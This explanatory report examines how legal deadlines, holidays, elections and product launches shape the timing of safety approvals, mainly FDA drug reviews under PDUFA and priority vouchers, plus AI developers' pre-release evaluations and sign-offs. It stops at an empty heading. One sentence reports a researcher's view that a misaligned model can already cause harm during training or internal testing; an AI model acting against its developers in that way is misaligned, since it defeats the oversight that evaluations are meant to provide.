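# How political and commercial calendars affect the timing of safety approvals

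## How safety approvals are timed and how to tell when a date has distorted one

A safety approval is a decision to release a product, or to let people use it, because someone has judged its risks acceptable. Regulators make many of these decisions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug before a company may sell it, and nuclear regulators approve a reactor before it starts. In other cases the maker decides, as when an AI company judges that a new model is ready for its customers. Approval is supposed to come when the evidence is good enough, but legal deadlines, holidays, elections and launch events can also affect its timing.

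Calendar pressure is pressure to decide by a certain date, or to hold a decision until after it, when the date has nothing to do with the state of the evidence. A minister's wish to announce a vaccine before polling day is one example. The urgency of an epidemic is different, because people die each week that there is no working vaccine, which is a good reason to decide sooner and accept more doubt. When an epidemic and an election both create pressure for early approval, it is hard to tell afterwards which one influenced the decision.

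### The two errors

An approval decision can go wrong by passing something dangerous or by holding back something useful. Writers on drug regulation often call the first a Type I error and the second a Type II error. People who test AI models use different terms. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes false negatives, where a test misses a model's dangerous ability, and false positives, where testers overestimate the danger. Confusingly, the false negative corresponds to the Type I error, because it leads a company to pass something dangerous.

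For a given amount of evidence, a stricter rule makes approving a dangerous product rarer and withholding a useful one more common. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, treat drug approval as this kind of trade-off and look for the lowest expected loss. In a simplified version of the reasoning, suppose p is the probability that a product is dangerous, given the evidence so far. Approving a dangerous product causes a loss of D, and withholding a useful one causes a loss of U. The expected loss is p × D for approval and (1 − p) × U for refusal, so approval is better when p is below U / (U + D). If D is ten times U, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9 percent.

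More testing gives a better estimate of p but makes users wait longer. The formula doesn't include elections or trade shows, but their dates can still distort the decision. Reviewers may stop testing early, which leaves p a rough guess, or approve at a value of p that they would otherwise have refused.

### Three kinds of date

A formal deadline is a decision date set by a law or an agreement, with a consequence for missing it. The FDA's deadlines for new drugs run on a review clock, which is the time allowed for a decision, counted from the day the company files its application. An informal deadline is a date that people work towards although no rule imposes it, such as the end of the year or the last day before a holiday. A third kind of deadline comes from an outside event that the safety decision has to fit around, such as an election or a product launch like the one at which OpenAI presented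 its model GPT-4o in 2024.

Deadlines, holidays, elections and product launches can each hurry a decision or delay it. A reviewer with a ten-month deadline may sign in the tenth month with questions still open, but one who could have finished in six months may also take all ten, because there is no penalty for waiting. Before a holiday, some officials rush to finish their pending cases, while others put the hard ones off until January. A government may want good news before an election, or may want to keep a contentious decision out of the campaign. A company may cut its testing to make a launch event, or hold back a finished and well-tested product for weeks so that it can present it on stage. Delay is not automatically the careful option, because while it lasts people go without a product that may be useful, just as they would if it had been wrongly rejected.

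### Regulators and developers

The Cato Institute (2016), a libertarian think tank, calls a regulator a "gatekeeper" if it must approve a product before the product can be sold. The FDA is a gatekeeper, so a drug stays off the market if the agency misses its deadline for a decision.

Critics of the agency argue that this position makes it too cautious. The victims of a harmful drug are visible and the officials who approved it are blamed, whereas few people ever learn that a drug still under review would have helped them. Wrongly withheld products are usually a "media non-event", in the Cato Institute's phrase, and manufacturers hesitate to antagonise the FDA by complaining. *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, an academic paper by Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), argues that the FDA puts too much weight on errors of commission compared with errors of omission, and that its desire to avoid blame makes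 the bias worse. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction*, a page on a website hostile to the agency, concedes that organised and vocal patients, above all people with AIDS, have made officials face consequences for withholding approval. The size of the bias is debatable, since much of the writing on it comes from people who want lighter regulation, but the incentive itself is plausible.

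AI developers mostly approve their own releases. Some rules do cover frontier models, the most capable of their time. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* responds to a Californian transparency law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which both call for risk assessments and reports. Neither requires the company to wait for an official's approval before releasing a model. Outside testing before release depends largely on companies' goodwill. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side".

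Unlike a drug regulator, an AI developer probably also feels the effects of a needless delay more than those of a wrong approval. If it launches late, it immediately loses sales and attention, while much of the harm from a dangerous model would come later and fall on other people, though the company could expect lawsuits after a disaster. These incentives suggest that a launch date would push an AI company towards approval harder than a legal deadline pushes a drug agency, but this has to be checked in each case.

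### From a trained model to a release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (use by the company's own staff) and external deployment. Pre-release evaluations, which test a model for dangerous abilities and behaviour, take place before external deployment. In its governance framework, OpenAI describes a suite of tests used as a proxy for whether a model has reached a new tier of risk. The framework has three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. A model in the second weapons tier, for instance, gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat.

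Some of these tests can help rule out a tier, but none alone proves that a model has reached it. To settle the matter, the company also considers expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out harmful behaviour) and expensive outside evaluations. It treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. The evidence that decides doubtful cases is therefore slow to collect, and a close launch date leaves the least time for it.

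Third-party evaluators, organisations outside the developer, also usually test its models before release. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), they work on early saved versions of the model, in some cases with fewer safeguards switched on, and some of them can read the model's written reasoning. They sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. OpenAI offers them payment that never depends on the result. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, values these evaluators partly because they bring their own methods, which show whether a safety conclusion holds up under a different kind of test.

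Calendar pressure affects how long outside evaluators get to test a model. The EU code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. They write that testers with three weeks or less can try basic prompts and existing benchmarks and catch the obvious problems, but usually lack the time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that their time had shrunk from weeks to days. Researchers also often share one rate-limited connection to the model with other testers, which further limits how much testing they can do in that time.

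Longer windows have a drawback besides delay. Developers keep changing a model until shortly before launch, so a team that starts 20 business days early may test something rather different from what the public gets, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge. A team that waits for the final version may have no time left. In 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute could not properly verify the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), although lack of time may not have been the cause. If the release date is fixed, the only real solution is to freeze the model earlier.

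The next step is the sign-off, in which a named person or body records a decision that the release may go ahead. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then advises whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. The leaders who make the final decision at this stage are therefore also responsible for the launch schedule. The company also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what conditions could invalidate that reasoning.

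Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, must approve some of its risk reports along with the board. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, this applies when the decision to go ahead rests partly on a marginal risk assessment. Marginal risk is what a model adds to the risk that other companies' models already pose. Since April 2026, the Trust can also request an outside review of risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's record of changes to the policy.

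The public sees the results of a model's safety tests in its system card, a report the developer usually publishes when the model launches, so any gap outsiders find in the testing comes to light after the decision to release the model.

Parts of this sequence were changing in late 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, began working inside the company in November. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Approval is also gradually moving earlier, towards training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue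 a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, believes a misaligned model can already do harm during training or internal tests. If he is right, the dates of training runs and internal tests are worth watching as well as the launch date.

### Three questions to ask of a date

Three questions help to tell whether a date distorted an approval.

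1. Did decisions bunch near the date?
2. Did the reviewers gather less evidence, or apply a lower standard?
3. Did worse outcomes follow?

Bunching means more decisions just before a date than an even flow of work would produce. It is the easiest of the three to measure, since it takes only a list of dates, but it is the weakest evidence that a date has distorted an approval. A hypothetical regulator receives 60 applications on 1 January. Its reviewers spend 200 hours on each and finish them all by the end of June. The files then wait for a director, who would normally sign five a month from July until the following June. But the legislature sets a deadline of 31 October, so the director signs five files in each of July, August and September, and the other 45 in October. This is heavy bunching, since an even flow over the four months would have given 15 in October. Yet every file still had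 its 200 hours of review. The deadline only shortened the wait for a signature, and 40 products reached the public an average of four and a half months sooner.

A second regulator has the same deadline and approves the same number of files in the same months. But its reviewers had finished only 15 files by the end of September, and they approved the other 45 in October after spending 80 hours on each. A chart of decision dates looks identical for both agencies, so telling whether the deadline distorted the approvals requires records of review hours, tests that staff planned and then dropped, conditions they waived, and objections nobody answered.

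A poorly reviewed product may still be safe, and harm after an approval does not prove that the review was poor. To answer the third question, researchers therefore compare groups of approvals and often report the result as an odds ratio. An invented example has 200 approvals, 50 of them in the last weeks before a deadline.

| | Serious safety problem later | No such problem |
|---|---|---|
| Approval just before the deadline | 10 | 40 |
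| Approval at another time | 15 | 135 |

The odds of a problem are the number of products with one divided by the number without. They are 10/40, or 0.25, for products approved just before the deadline and 15/135, or about 0.11, for the rest. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.25, where 1 would mean no difference. Problems were twice as common among the deadline approvals (20 percent against 10 percent), not 2.25 times as common. When two groups differ, the odds ratio is always further from 1 than the ratio of the percentages, and the two are close only when problems are rare. Researchers use odds ratios anyway because logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, produces them and can adjust them for other differences between the groups.

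The association could also be due to chance. *Meta-analysis for Epidemiologic Studies on the Relationship between Smoking and Parkinson’s Disease* gives the usual formula for a 95 percent interval. If a, b, c and d are the four counts in the table, the interval runs from the odds ratio divided by exp(1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)) to the odds ratio multiplied by the same number. Here it is 0.94 to 5.39, which includes 1, so these 200 approvals are compatible with no effect. With four times as many approvals in the same proportions, the interval would narrow to 1.45 to 3.48, and chance would become a poor explanation.

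Hard cases take longer, so they tend to be approved near the deadline, and a larger sample does not correct for this. Suppose that 30 of the 50 deadline approvals were for new kinds of product, but only 30 of the 150 others were. Suppose too that new kinds of product run into trouble 30 percent of the time and familiar ones 5 percent, regardless of when they are approved. The deadline group then has 9 + 1 = 10 problems and the other group has 9 + 6 = 15, exactly the counts in the table, even though the deadline has done no harm. The odds ratio is 1 within each kind of product. Anyone who compares drug approvals just before an FDA deadline with the rest has to account for this difference in the mix of cases.

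Many safety approvals are one-off decisions, such as those for a single rocket launch or AI release, so there is no group of approvals to count. Evidence about these approvals has to come mostly from the second question. It helps to know what the responsible people wanted to test before anyone set the date, what they had tested when they signed, and whether those who objected changed their minds because of new data or because the deadline had arrived.

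## The FDA's review deadlines and later drug safety problems

New drugs are useful for studying calendar pressure because the FDA has decided on hundreds of them against deadlines it knew in advance, and later withdrawals and warnings show which ones had safety problems. The deadlines come from the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA). In the two decades before the act, the agency faced no effective time limit, and critics complained more about slow approvals than about rejections. Under the act, drug companies pay fees that the FDA uses to hire reviewers, and in return the agency commits to deciding by a certain date. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) describes this as a bargain in which the agency gained staff, while companies and patient groups expected quicker access to new treatments.

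### How the clock runs

The original deadlines were 12 months for a standard drug and six for a priority drug, meaning one that treats a disease with no satisfactory therapy or improves significantly on existing treatments. The standard deadline fell to 10 months when Congress renewed the law in 1997. The agency is expected to meet the deadline for 90% of applications.

The FDA has a financial reason to meet its review deadlines, because Congress has to renew the fee programme every five years and a poor record could put that funding at risk. In 2008, fees covered about half of the $680 million that the FDA was spending on new drug reviews, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. There is no fine for a late decision, and once a deadline has passed, the drug can no longer count towards the year's target, so the agency has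 much less reason to hurry.

The FDA can meet a deadline without approving the drug by sending the company a list of deficiencies, now called a complete response letter. This ends the review and leaves the company to fix the problems and apply again. The FDA can also extend the deadline by three months if the company submits a major amendment, such as a large new set of trial data. Before 2012, an amendment could extend the deadline only if it arrived in the last three months of a review, but now it can arrive at any point. Reviewers who only want more time with the existing data get no extension, and must either send the letter or miss the deadline.

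The 2012 renewal also changed when the review clock starts for drugs with a new active ingredient. It now starts after a 60-day check that the application is complete, so a standard review can take 12 months from submission and a priority review eight. The renewal added a meeting late in the review where the company and the reviewers can raise problems before the final weeks. The 2017 and 2022 renewals kept this structure, and the current law runs until September 2027.

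### The 2008 study

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his coauthors, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, looked for a link between these deadlines and safety in 313 new drugs. Approval was 3.4 times as likely in the two months before a deadline as at other times. Of the 97 drugs approved in those two months, 7 (7.2 percent) later left the market for safety reasons, compared with 4 of the 216 (1.9 percent) approved at other times. The odds ratio was 5.5, with a 95 percent interval from 1.3 to 27.8. Ten of the drugs approved just before a deadline later received new boxed warnings, the most serious kind on a US drug label, compared with 4 of the others.

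These large ratios are based on very few drugs. If drugs in the deadline group had been withdrawn at the other group's rate, about two would have been withdrawn instead of seven, so the whole effect on withdrawals is a difference of about five drugs. The confidence interval is compatible with anything from a slight increase in the odds to an enormous one. It excludes 1, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but only if every drug was classified correctly.

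That condition matters a lot with numbers this small. The formula in the previous section gives an odds ratio of 4.1 for the raw counts, with an interval from 1.2 to 14.4. The published 5.5 presumably comes from a model that adjusts for other differences between the drugs. If just one date were wrong, and one of the seven withdrawn drugs had really won approval just outside the two-month window, the raw odds ratio would drop to 2.8, with an interval from 0.8 to 9.5, and would no longer be statistically significant.

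### The dispute over the data

The FDA found mistakes in the dataset. Letters from Carpenter and Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist, followed in July 2008. Carpenter conceded that the study had omitted "four or five" boxed warnings but said the FDA's own records had missed many more. He released the raw data with a 151-page memo. In the corrected figures reported by KFF Health News, 15 percent of 88 deadline drugs had a withdrawal or a boxed warning, compared with 5 percent of 226 others. The study's original figures were 14 and 3 percent.

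The correction narrowed the gap but did not close it. The corrected percentages correspond to about 13 of the 88 drugs in the deadline group and 11 of the 226 in the other, which gives a raw odds ratio of roughly 3.4, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 7.9. This result is more reliable than the one for withdrawals alone because it rests on about 24 events instead of 11. But the deadline group had also shrunk from 97 drugs to 88 while the other grew from 216 to 226, which suggests that several drugs had originally been in the wrong group.

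Carpenter and colleagues then returned to the question with more data. To study timing, they used 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008 and estimated the hazard of approval for each month of review, meaning the chance that a drug still under review at the start of the month is approved during it. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, the hazard was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and it fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth. Before 1992, the hazard in the sixth month had been comparatively low.

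The results for standard drugs are stronger evidence that deadlines affect approval timing, because Congress changed the deadline for these drugs. Before the law set a deadline, approvals did not peak around month 10 or 12. Under the 12-month deadline they peaked in month 12, and after 1997, approvals in month 10 rose sharply from their level under the old rule. The drop after month 10 was not statistically significant. Still, it is hard to think of anything other than the deadline that would have shifted approvals this way. Hard cases take longer to review, but that does not explain why approvals in month 10 rose when the law changed.

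For safety, the team compared 337 drugs from 1993 onwards. They adjusted for the year of submission, the disease, priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and the company's experience with the FDA. Approval in the last two months before the deadline went with higher odds of each kind of trouble:

| Later event | Odds ratio for approval just before the deadline | Statistically significant? |
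|---|---|---|
| New boxed warning | 3.27 | Yes |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 | Yes |
| A dosage form discontinued | 1.54 | No |

Official safety alerts were also significantly more common. The team repeated the analysis on matched pairs and groups of similar drugs. The size of the effect varied, but none of the checks produced a significant result in the opposite direction.

They also looked for signs that reviewers gathered less evidence under the deadlines, which might explain the later safety problems. The FDA often asks a committee of outside experts about difficult applications, and these meetings nearly always discuss what warnings should go on the label. In a sample of approvals from 1986 to 2006, drugs under a deadline were significantly less likely to have gone before such a committee than drugs without one. Within the deadline years, drugs approved in the final two months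 before their deadlines were also less likely to have had a committee review than the rest, but this difference was significant in only one of two models. A 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general is consistent with these findings, as FDA staff described a rush to finish labels at the end of reviews. Committee meetings are only a rough measure of care, however, because an agency with more staff may need outside advice less often, and the fees had paid for many more reviewers.

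Carpenter and colleagues also tried to estimate the harm to patients. In their data, each safety withdrawal was linked to nearly 30,000 additional reports of adverse events associated with a death. They rightly warn against treating this figure as a count of people harmed by the deadlines. Doctors and companies file such reports on suspicion, many events are never reported, and a drug already in the news may attract more reports.

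Three FDA economists, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, disputed the safety result. In *Time Enough for Safety*, they argue that the larger study left out obvious confounding variables and still contained clear errors. Using their own cleaned data and additional variables, they found that the relationship between time constraints and later safety events was "neither robust nor statistically significant". All three then worked with two more FDA colleagues on *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (2017), published in the journal *Drug Safety*. Using an internal FDA database of 219 new drugs, they found no association between the timing of approval within the review and later boxed warnings or withdrawals. Drugs that had received priority review, or that already carried a boxed warning when they reached the market, were more likely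 to get a new boxed warning later.

This suggests that the drugs approved close to the deadline may have differed from the others to begin with. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for priority status, but the variables they list don't include whether a drug had a boxed warning at approval. Drugs with known dangers may be more likely both to need the full review period and to turn out to have other dangers.

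Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since the economists work for the agency whose decisions are in question and Carpenter was defending a result that had attracted wide attention. The FDA team's null result is limited by its sample of 219 drugs with few serious events, which could easily miss a moderate effect. The bunching is well established, and the deadlines almost certainly caused it. A link with safety problems is reasonable to suspect but unproven, and the original fivefold figure is too unreliable to quote as the size of the effect.

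Even a confirmed link would not show whether PDUFA has harmed patients overall. These safety comparisons are all between drugs reviewed under the law, and they leave out the benefit to people who received a good drug several months earlier. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the net benefit may still have been positive.

### Why a reward for punctuality can lower the standard

Carpenter and Grimmer (2009), in *The Downside of Deadlines*, give a theoretical reason to expect such an effect. In their model, a regulator doesn't know the true quality of a product but learns about it as evidence comes in. The regulator begins with a guess, a normal distribution with mean m and variance s. By time t the evidence adds up to x, which is the true quality multiplied by t, plus random noise with variance σ²t. The best estimate of quality is then

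(m/s + x/σ²) / (1/s + t/σ²).

This estimate is a weighted average of the initial guess and the data, with the data counting for more over time. A second source of evidence is adverse events, such as heart attacks among trial patients. Each event lowers the running score immediately, while a long period without one slowly raises it. The regulator approves the product the first time its score reaches a threshold. The threshold falls over time even without a deadline, because there is less and less to learn by waiting.

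For example, if m = 0, s = 1, σ² = 4, adverse events are left out, and evidence arrives at a steady rate of 1 a month, then the estimate after t months is t / (t + 4). That is 0.5 after four months and 0.75 after twelve. With a fixed bar of 0.7, the regulator approves the product a little after the ninth month.

A bonus for approving before the deadline would give the regulator a reason to approve besides the product's merits, so it would require a lower score. If the required score falls from 0.7 to 0.5, approval comes after four months. For a good product, this is only a benefit. But a mediocre product with lucky early results may also reach 0.5, even though its score would have fallen with more data and never come near 0.7.

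When the deadline passes, the bonus disappears and the bar jumps back up. Any product with a score between the lower and higher bars has already been approved, so no product passes for a while. This matches the peak and trough in the FDA's record. Carpenter and Grimmer prove that a larger bonus never slows an approval and never reduces the chance of approving a product that should have failed (a Type I error). A later deadline with the same bonus doesn't reduce this chance either, because the bar stays low for longer.

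In the simulations, raising the bonus barely changes the error rate when the bonus is small or already very large, but increases it steeply in between. A legislature could therefore raise the stakes several times, see no damage, and wrongly conclude that the next increase would also be safe.

The model fits PDUFA imperfectly. Its regulator earns the bonus only by approving a drug, whereas the FDA can also meet its deadline by refusing approval in a complete response letter. Near the deadline, the FDA may therefore refuse a doubtful application that it would have approved after another month of work, which is a Type II error. The pressure to approve rather than refuse must come from elsewhere, perhaps from patients and companies who have been waiting for the date. The model also treats approval as practically irreversible and omits how Congress might respond once it sees the mistakes.

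Simple arithmetic can show the basic conflict. Suppose 100 products are ready for a decision and 10 of them are dangerous, but nobody knows which. Another month of review would catch 5 of the 10. Each dangerous approval does 100 units of harm to the public, and each product delayed by a month does 3 units of harm because patients go without it.

| Effect of one more month, for all 100 products | Units |
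|---|---|
| Harm avoided (5 × 100) | +500 |
| Cost of delay (100 × 3) | −300 |
| Result for the public | +200 |
| Penalty for lateness (100 × 4) | −400 |
| Result for an agency that also bears the penalty | −200 |

Waiting benefits the public by 2 units per product, but a lateness penalty of 4 leaves the agency with a net loss of 2. With any penalty above 2, an agency that follows its own interest will approve all 100 products now, even if it cares about patients as much as it should.

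The deadline would do good if the numbers were different. If the extra month caught only 2 dangerous products, waiting would leave the public 1 unit worse off per product, but an agency too afraid of blame might wait anyway. A penalty for missing the deadline would then correct its excessive caution. The right deadline depends on how much another month of review would find, which varies from drug to drug. A fixed deadline can't adjust for this, so reviewers need some kind of extension when more evidence is on its way.

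### Reviews in one to two months

In June 2025 the FDA's commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, introduced national priority vouchers, which promised a small group of drugs a decision one to two months after a company submits its final application. The ordinary PDUFA goals range from six to 12 months (Tobolowsky, Butler and Livornese, 2025, *FDA's New Priority Voucher Pilot Program Has Landed*). To qualify, a drug has to serve one of five national priorities. Three concern health crises, breakthrough treatments and unmet medical needs, but the other two are lower prices and manufacturing in the United States, which do not affect how fast anyone can check a drug's safety.

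The headline review time excludes about 60 days of planned contact with the FDA before submission, followed by a shortened check that the application is complete. FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* page says that companies can submit sections as they finish them, that voucher drugs must meet the same standards as any others, and that the usual part of the agency still makes the final decision. If reviewers do start earlier and work on fewer applications at once, a shorter deadline need not mean less review.

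Some accounts from inside the agency were less reassuring. The Associated Press (2026) spoke to seven current or recently departed employees. People involved in the review of Eli Lilly's obesity pill, orforglipron, said the company pressed the FDA to finish its usual 60-day completeness check in one week, and the two sides agreed on two weeks. One person said that data on the drug's chemistry appeared to be missing, and that when reviewers objected, a senior official told them they could overlook the regulations if the science was sound.

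Authority over the decisions was also unclear. George Tidmarsh, the head of the FDA's drug centre, declined to sign off on approvals under the programme because he doubted its legality, and Sara Brenner, the principal deputy commissioner, also declined. People familiar with the process told the Associated Press that a committee of senior leaders voted on approvals and that the reviewers had no vote, which is hard to reconcile with the agency's description. Dan Troy, the FDA's top lawyer under George W. Bush, thought the law gave the commissioner wide freedom to reorganise reviews.

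The White House's calendar also affected which drugs were chosen. FDA staff had to rush to vet vouchers for Lilly and Novo Nordisk before the president's news conference announcing the companies' price cuts. In April 2026 the president ordered the agency to give vouchers to suitable psychedelic drugs, and six days later it awarded three. These dates determined which drugs would get a fast review, but not whether the FDA would approve them.

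The new deadlines were fairly flexible. Reuters reported in January 2026 that the FDA had postponed decisions on four voucher drugs. Reviewers had planned to decide on Tzield, Sanofi's diabetes treatment, by 21 November 2025 but delayed because of reports of serious side effects and a death that they considered related to the treatment. For bitopertin, a drug for a rare blood disorder, they doubted whether one of the trial's measures of benefit was statistically sound and wanted to examine the risk of abuse. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a health policy professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the agency's willingness to wait "a very good sign".

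BioSpace reports that the original deadline for Lilly's pill was 20 May 2026, that the FDA's leaders then aimed for 28 March, and that the target later slipped to 10 April. The FDA approved the pill on 1 April. No fee revenue depended on any of these dates, so missing one would have had less serious consequences for reviewers than missing a PDUFA deadline, though the commissioner's promise still put pressure on them.

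The time the vouchers saved is harder to measure. The Center for Science in the Public Interest (2026), a consumer group that wants the FDA to end the programme, calculated that the first seven approvals came an average of 102 days after the agency announced the voucher. This average does not prove that the FDA broke its promise, because the review clock starts with the application, and some companies applied months after the announcement. The seven figures range from 3 to 189 days. The three-day case was Bizengri, a cancer drug whose review must have been nearly finished when the voucher arrived. Selecting such drugs makes a programme look faster than it is. The Associated Press also heard that FDA staff had deliberately picked some of the early drugs because they could vet them quickly.

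The voucher program also brought several drugs to approval at least eight months sooner, according to Reuters reporting cited in McGovern's *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (2026). The most persuasive case for the faster reviews is a combination of two Johnson & Johnson drugs for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The combination had cut the risk of death by 54 percent in a large trial, according to BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA's New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty* (2026). With evidence that strong, a few more months of review would probably have led to more deaths than it prevented.

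By 12 November 2026 the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs. Twelve drugs are far too few to show whether the speed did harm, even with years of follow-up, and the oldest approval was only eleven months old. If each drug had a 5 percent chance of a withdrawal or boxed warning, the rate for drugs approved away from the deadline in Carpenter's corrected data, there would be a 54 percent chance that none of the 12 had either. If the rate were 15 percent, as in the deadline group, that chance would still be 14 percent. Several of the 12 approvals were also for new uses or doses of medicines already on the market, whose risks doctors partly knew.

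The Center for Science in the Public Interest cites older evidence that drugs approved through other fast routes later had 38 percent more safety-related label changes than drugs approved through the standard route. But the FDA reserves most of these routes for serious diseases and novel treatments, so the comparison has the same weakness as the deadline studies.

The FDA has issued no new vouchers since Makary left in May. Reuters' sources said the agency had shelved the programme, but the health department said it was continuing. Career scientists had gone back to overseeing the review schedules for the nine drugs still in the programme.

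### Fewer reviewers under the same deadlines

The vouchers also took reviewers away from other work. The dermatology division at one point had to work only on bitopertin, according to press reports cited by the Center for Science in the Public Interest, and it eventually asked for more time. American Action Forum's *Assessing the FDA's Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* warned that companies without a voucher might wait longer, including those with drugs for equally serious diseases. An analysis of the voucher drugs alone would miss such delays.

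About 20 percent of the staff of the FDA's drug centre left in the year to January 2026. In November, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* that the agency had more than 1,000 vacancies and that the nominee for commissioner was still awaiting confirmation. PDUFA was supposed to increase staffing. Carpenter and Grimmer note that the number of FDA staff nearly doubled between 1988 and 2002, while the average approval time fell by more than five months. They say this makes it nearly impossible to separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the extra reviewers.

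The studies of PDUFA therefore describe deadlines that came with a large increase in staff, and they may understate the risk when staff numbers fall. With fewer reviewers and the same deadlines, the FDA has to spend fewer hours on each application, issue more refusals or miss more deadlines. In the example of the 100 products, reviewers who have fallen behind would find more dangerous products in an extra month, perhaps 7 instead of 5. Waiting would then gain the public 4 units per product, but the penalty of 4 would leave the agency with no net gain.

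## Drug approvals before year-ends, month-ends and holidays

Drug approvals bunch not only before the review deadlines the FDA has formally agreed to, but also before the end of the year and of each month, when no agreement requires it to finish a review. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, measured this bunching in several countries and examined whether the drugs approved in these rushes caused more harm.

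The US data cover 3,312 applications that the FDA approved between January 1980 and September 2016. Another 4,871 approvals, up to June 2014, come from the European Union's central regulator, several European countries, Japan, China and South Korea. In the US, 15.07 percent of approvals came in December, while the other months averaged 7.7 percent. Elsewhere, December had 21.06 percent and the other months averaged 7.2 percent. The foreign dates are less exact because they come from a commercial database and mark the day the database first lists a drug as registered or launched. Some may therefore reflect a company's launch plans as well as a regulator's decision.

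Approvals also rise late in the month. The US had 45.5 percent more approvals from the 21st onwards than in either of the month's first two ten-day periods, and the other countries had 50.5 percent more. The last period is slightly longer, but that accounts for only about 4 percentage points of the difference.

Holidays have a similar effect, but only where people celebrate them. In the week before Thanksgiving, the FDA approved more drugs than in an ordinary week outside December, while regulators in other countries approved slightly fewer. Approvals rose before Lunar New Year in the Asian countries and fell in the US and Europe. The Asian rise is significant only at the 10 percent level, a weaker standard than the usual 5 percent. The analysis also includes Japan among the countries that celebrate Lunar New Year, although Japan moved its new year to 1 January in the nineteenth century.

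### Why review clocks do not explain the surges

If applications arrive evenly through the year, their review deadlines are spread evenly too. The study also gives different targets for a standard review, about 300 days in the US, 210 in the EU and 360 in Japan, so the deadlines would not all fall in December. The team found no regulator with a quota of approvals for the calendar year. The FDA does cite its approvals when it asks Congress for money, but it counts them by fiscal year, which ends in September.

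The history of the US surge is further evidence, because December approvals were most common before the FDA had effective deadlines. *FDA APPROVES 15 OF 21 NEW MOLECULAR ENTITIES IN DECEMBER*, from the trade publication Pink Sheet, gives counts for 1982 to 1987, and Pink Sheet later added 1989. New molecular entities are drugs whose active ingredient the FDA has never approved before. The last two rows come from the FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2024* and *Novel Drug Approvals for 2025*, which use a slightly broader category.

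| Year | New drugs approved | Approved in December |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 28 | 6 (21%) |
| 1983 | 14 | 2 (14%) |
| 1984 | 22 | 8 (36%) |
| 1985 | 30 | 16 (53%) |
| 1986 | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| 1987 | 21 | 15 (71%) |
| 1989 | 23 | 10 (43%) |
| 2024 | 50 | 7 (14%) |
| 2025 | 46 | 7 (15%) |

Defending the agency, an FDA spokesperson said that almost 40 percent of approvals fell in December from the 1980s until 1992, when PDUFA introduced deadlines, and that approvals have been more evenly spread since, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA rush to meet drug approval deadlines doubles adverse patient effects*. This suggests that the formal deadlines weakened the informal year-end deadline, because once each application had its own due date, there was less room to leave it until the end of the year. The agency met these due dates 96 percent of the time in 2025, according to Eglovitch (2026)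 in *CDER approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, half for rare diseases*.

A mild December surge remains. Of the 96 drugs approved in 2024 and 2025, 14 were approved in December, compared with about eight if approvals had been spread evenly, although March 2024 had as many approvals as December 2024. Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Novel Approvals Peak Near Year-End, Analysis Of Last Decade Suggests* reports peaks in August, November and December for 2014 to 2023. Counts that include more kinds of approval don't show a consistent surge. BioWorld's *2024 closes with 228 US FDA approvals; December adds 19 drugs* puts 19 of that year's 228 approvals in December, which is what an even spread would give. Lanier's *US FDA caps 2025 with December high of 27 drug approvals* (2026) reports 27 of 226 in December 2025, the most of any month that year. The study's US figure of 15.07 percent therefore averages a heavy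 rush before 1992 with a much lighter one afterwards.

### Desk-clearing

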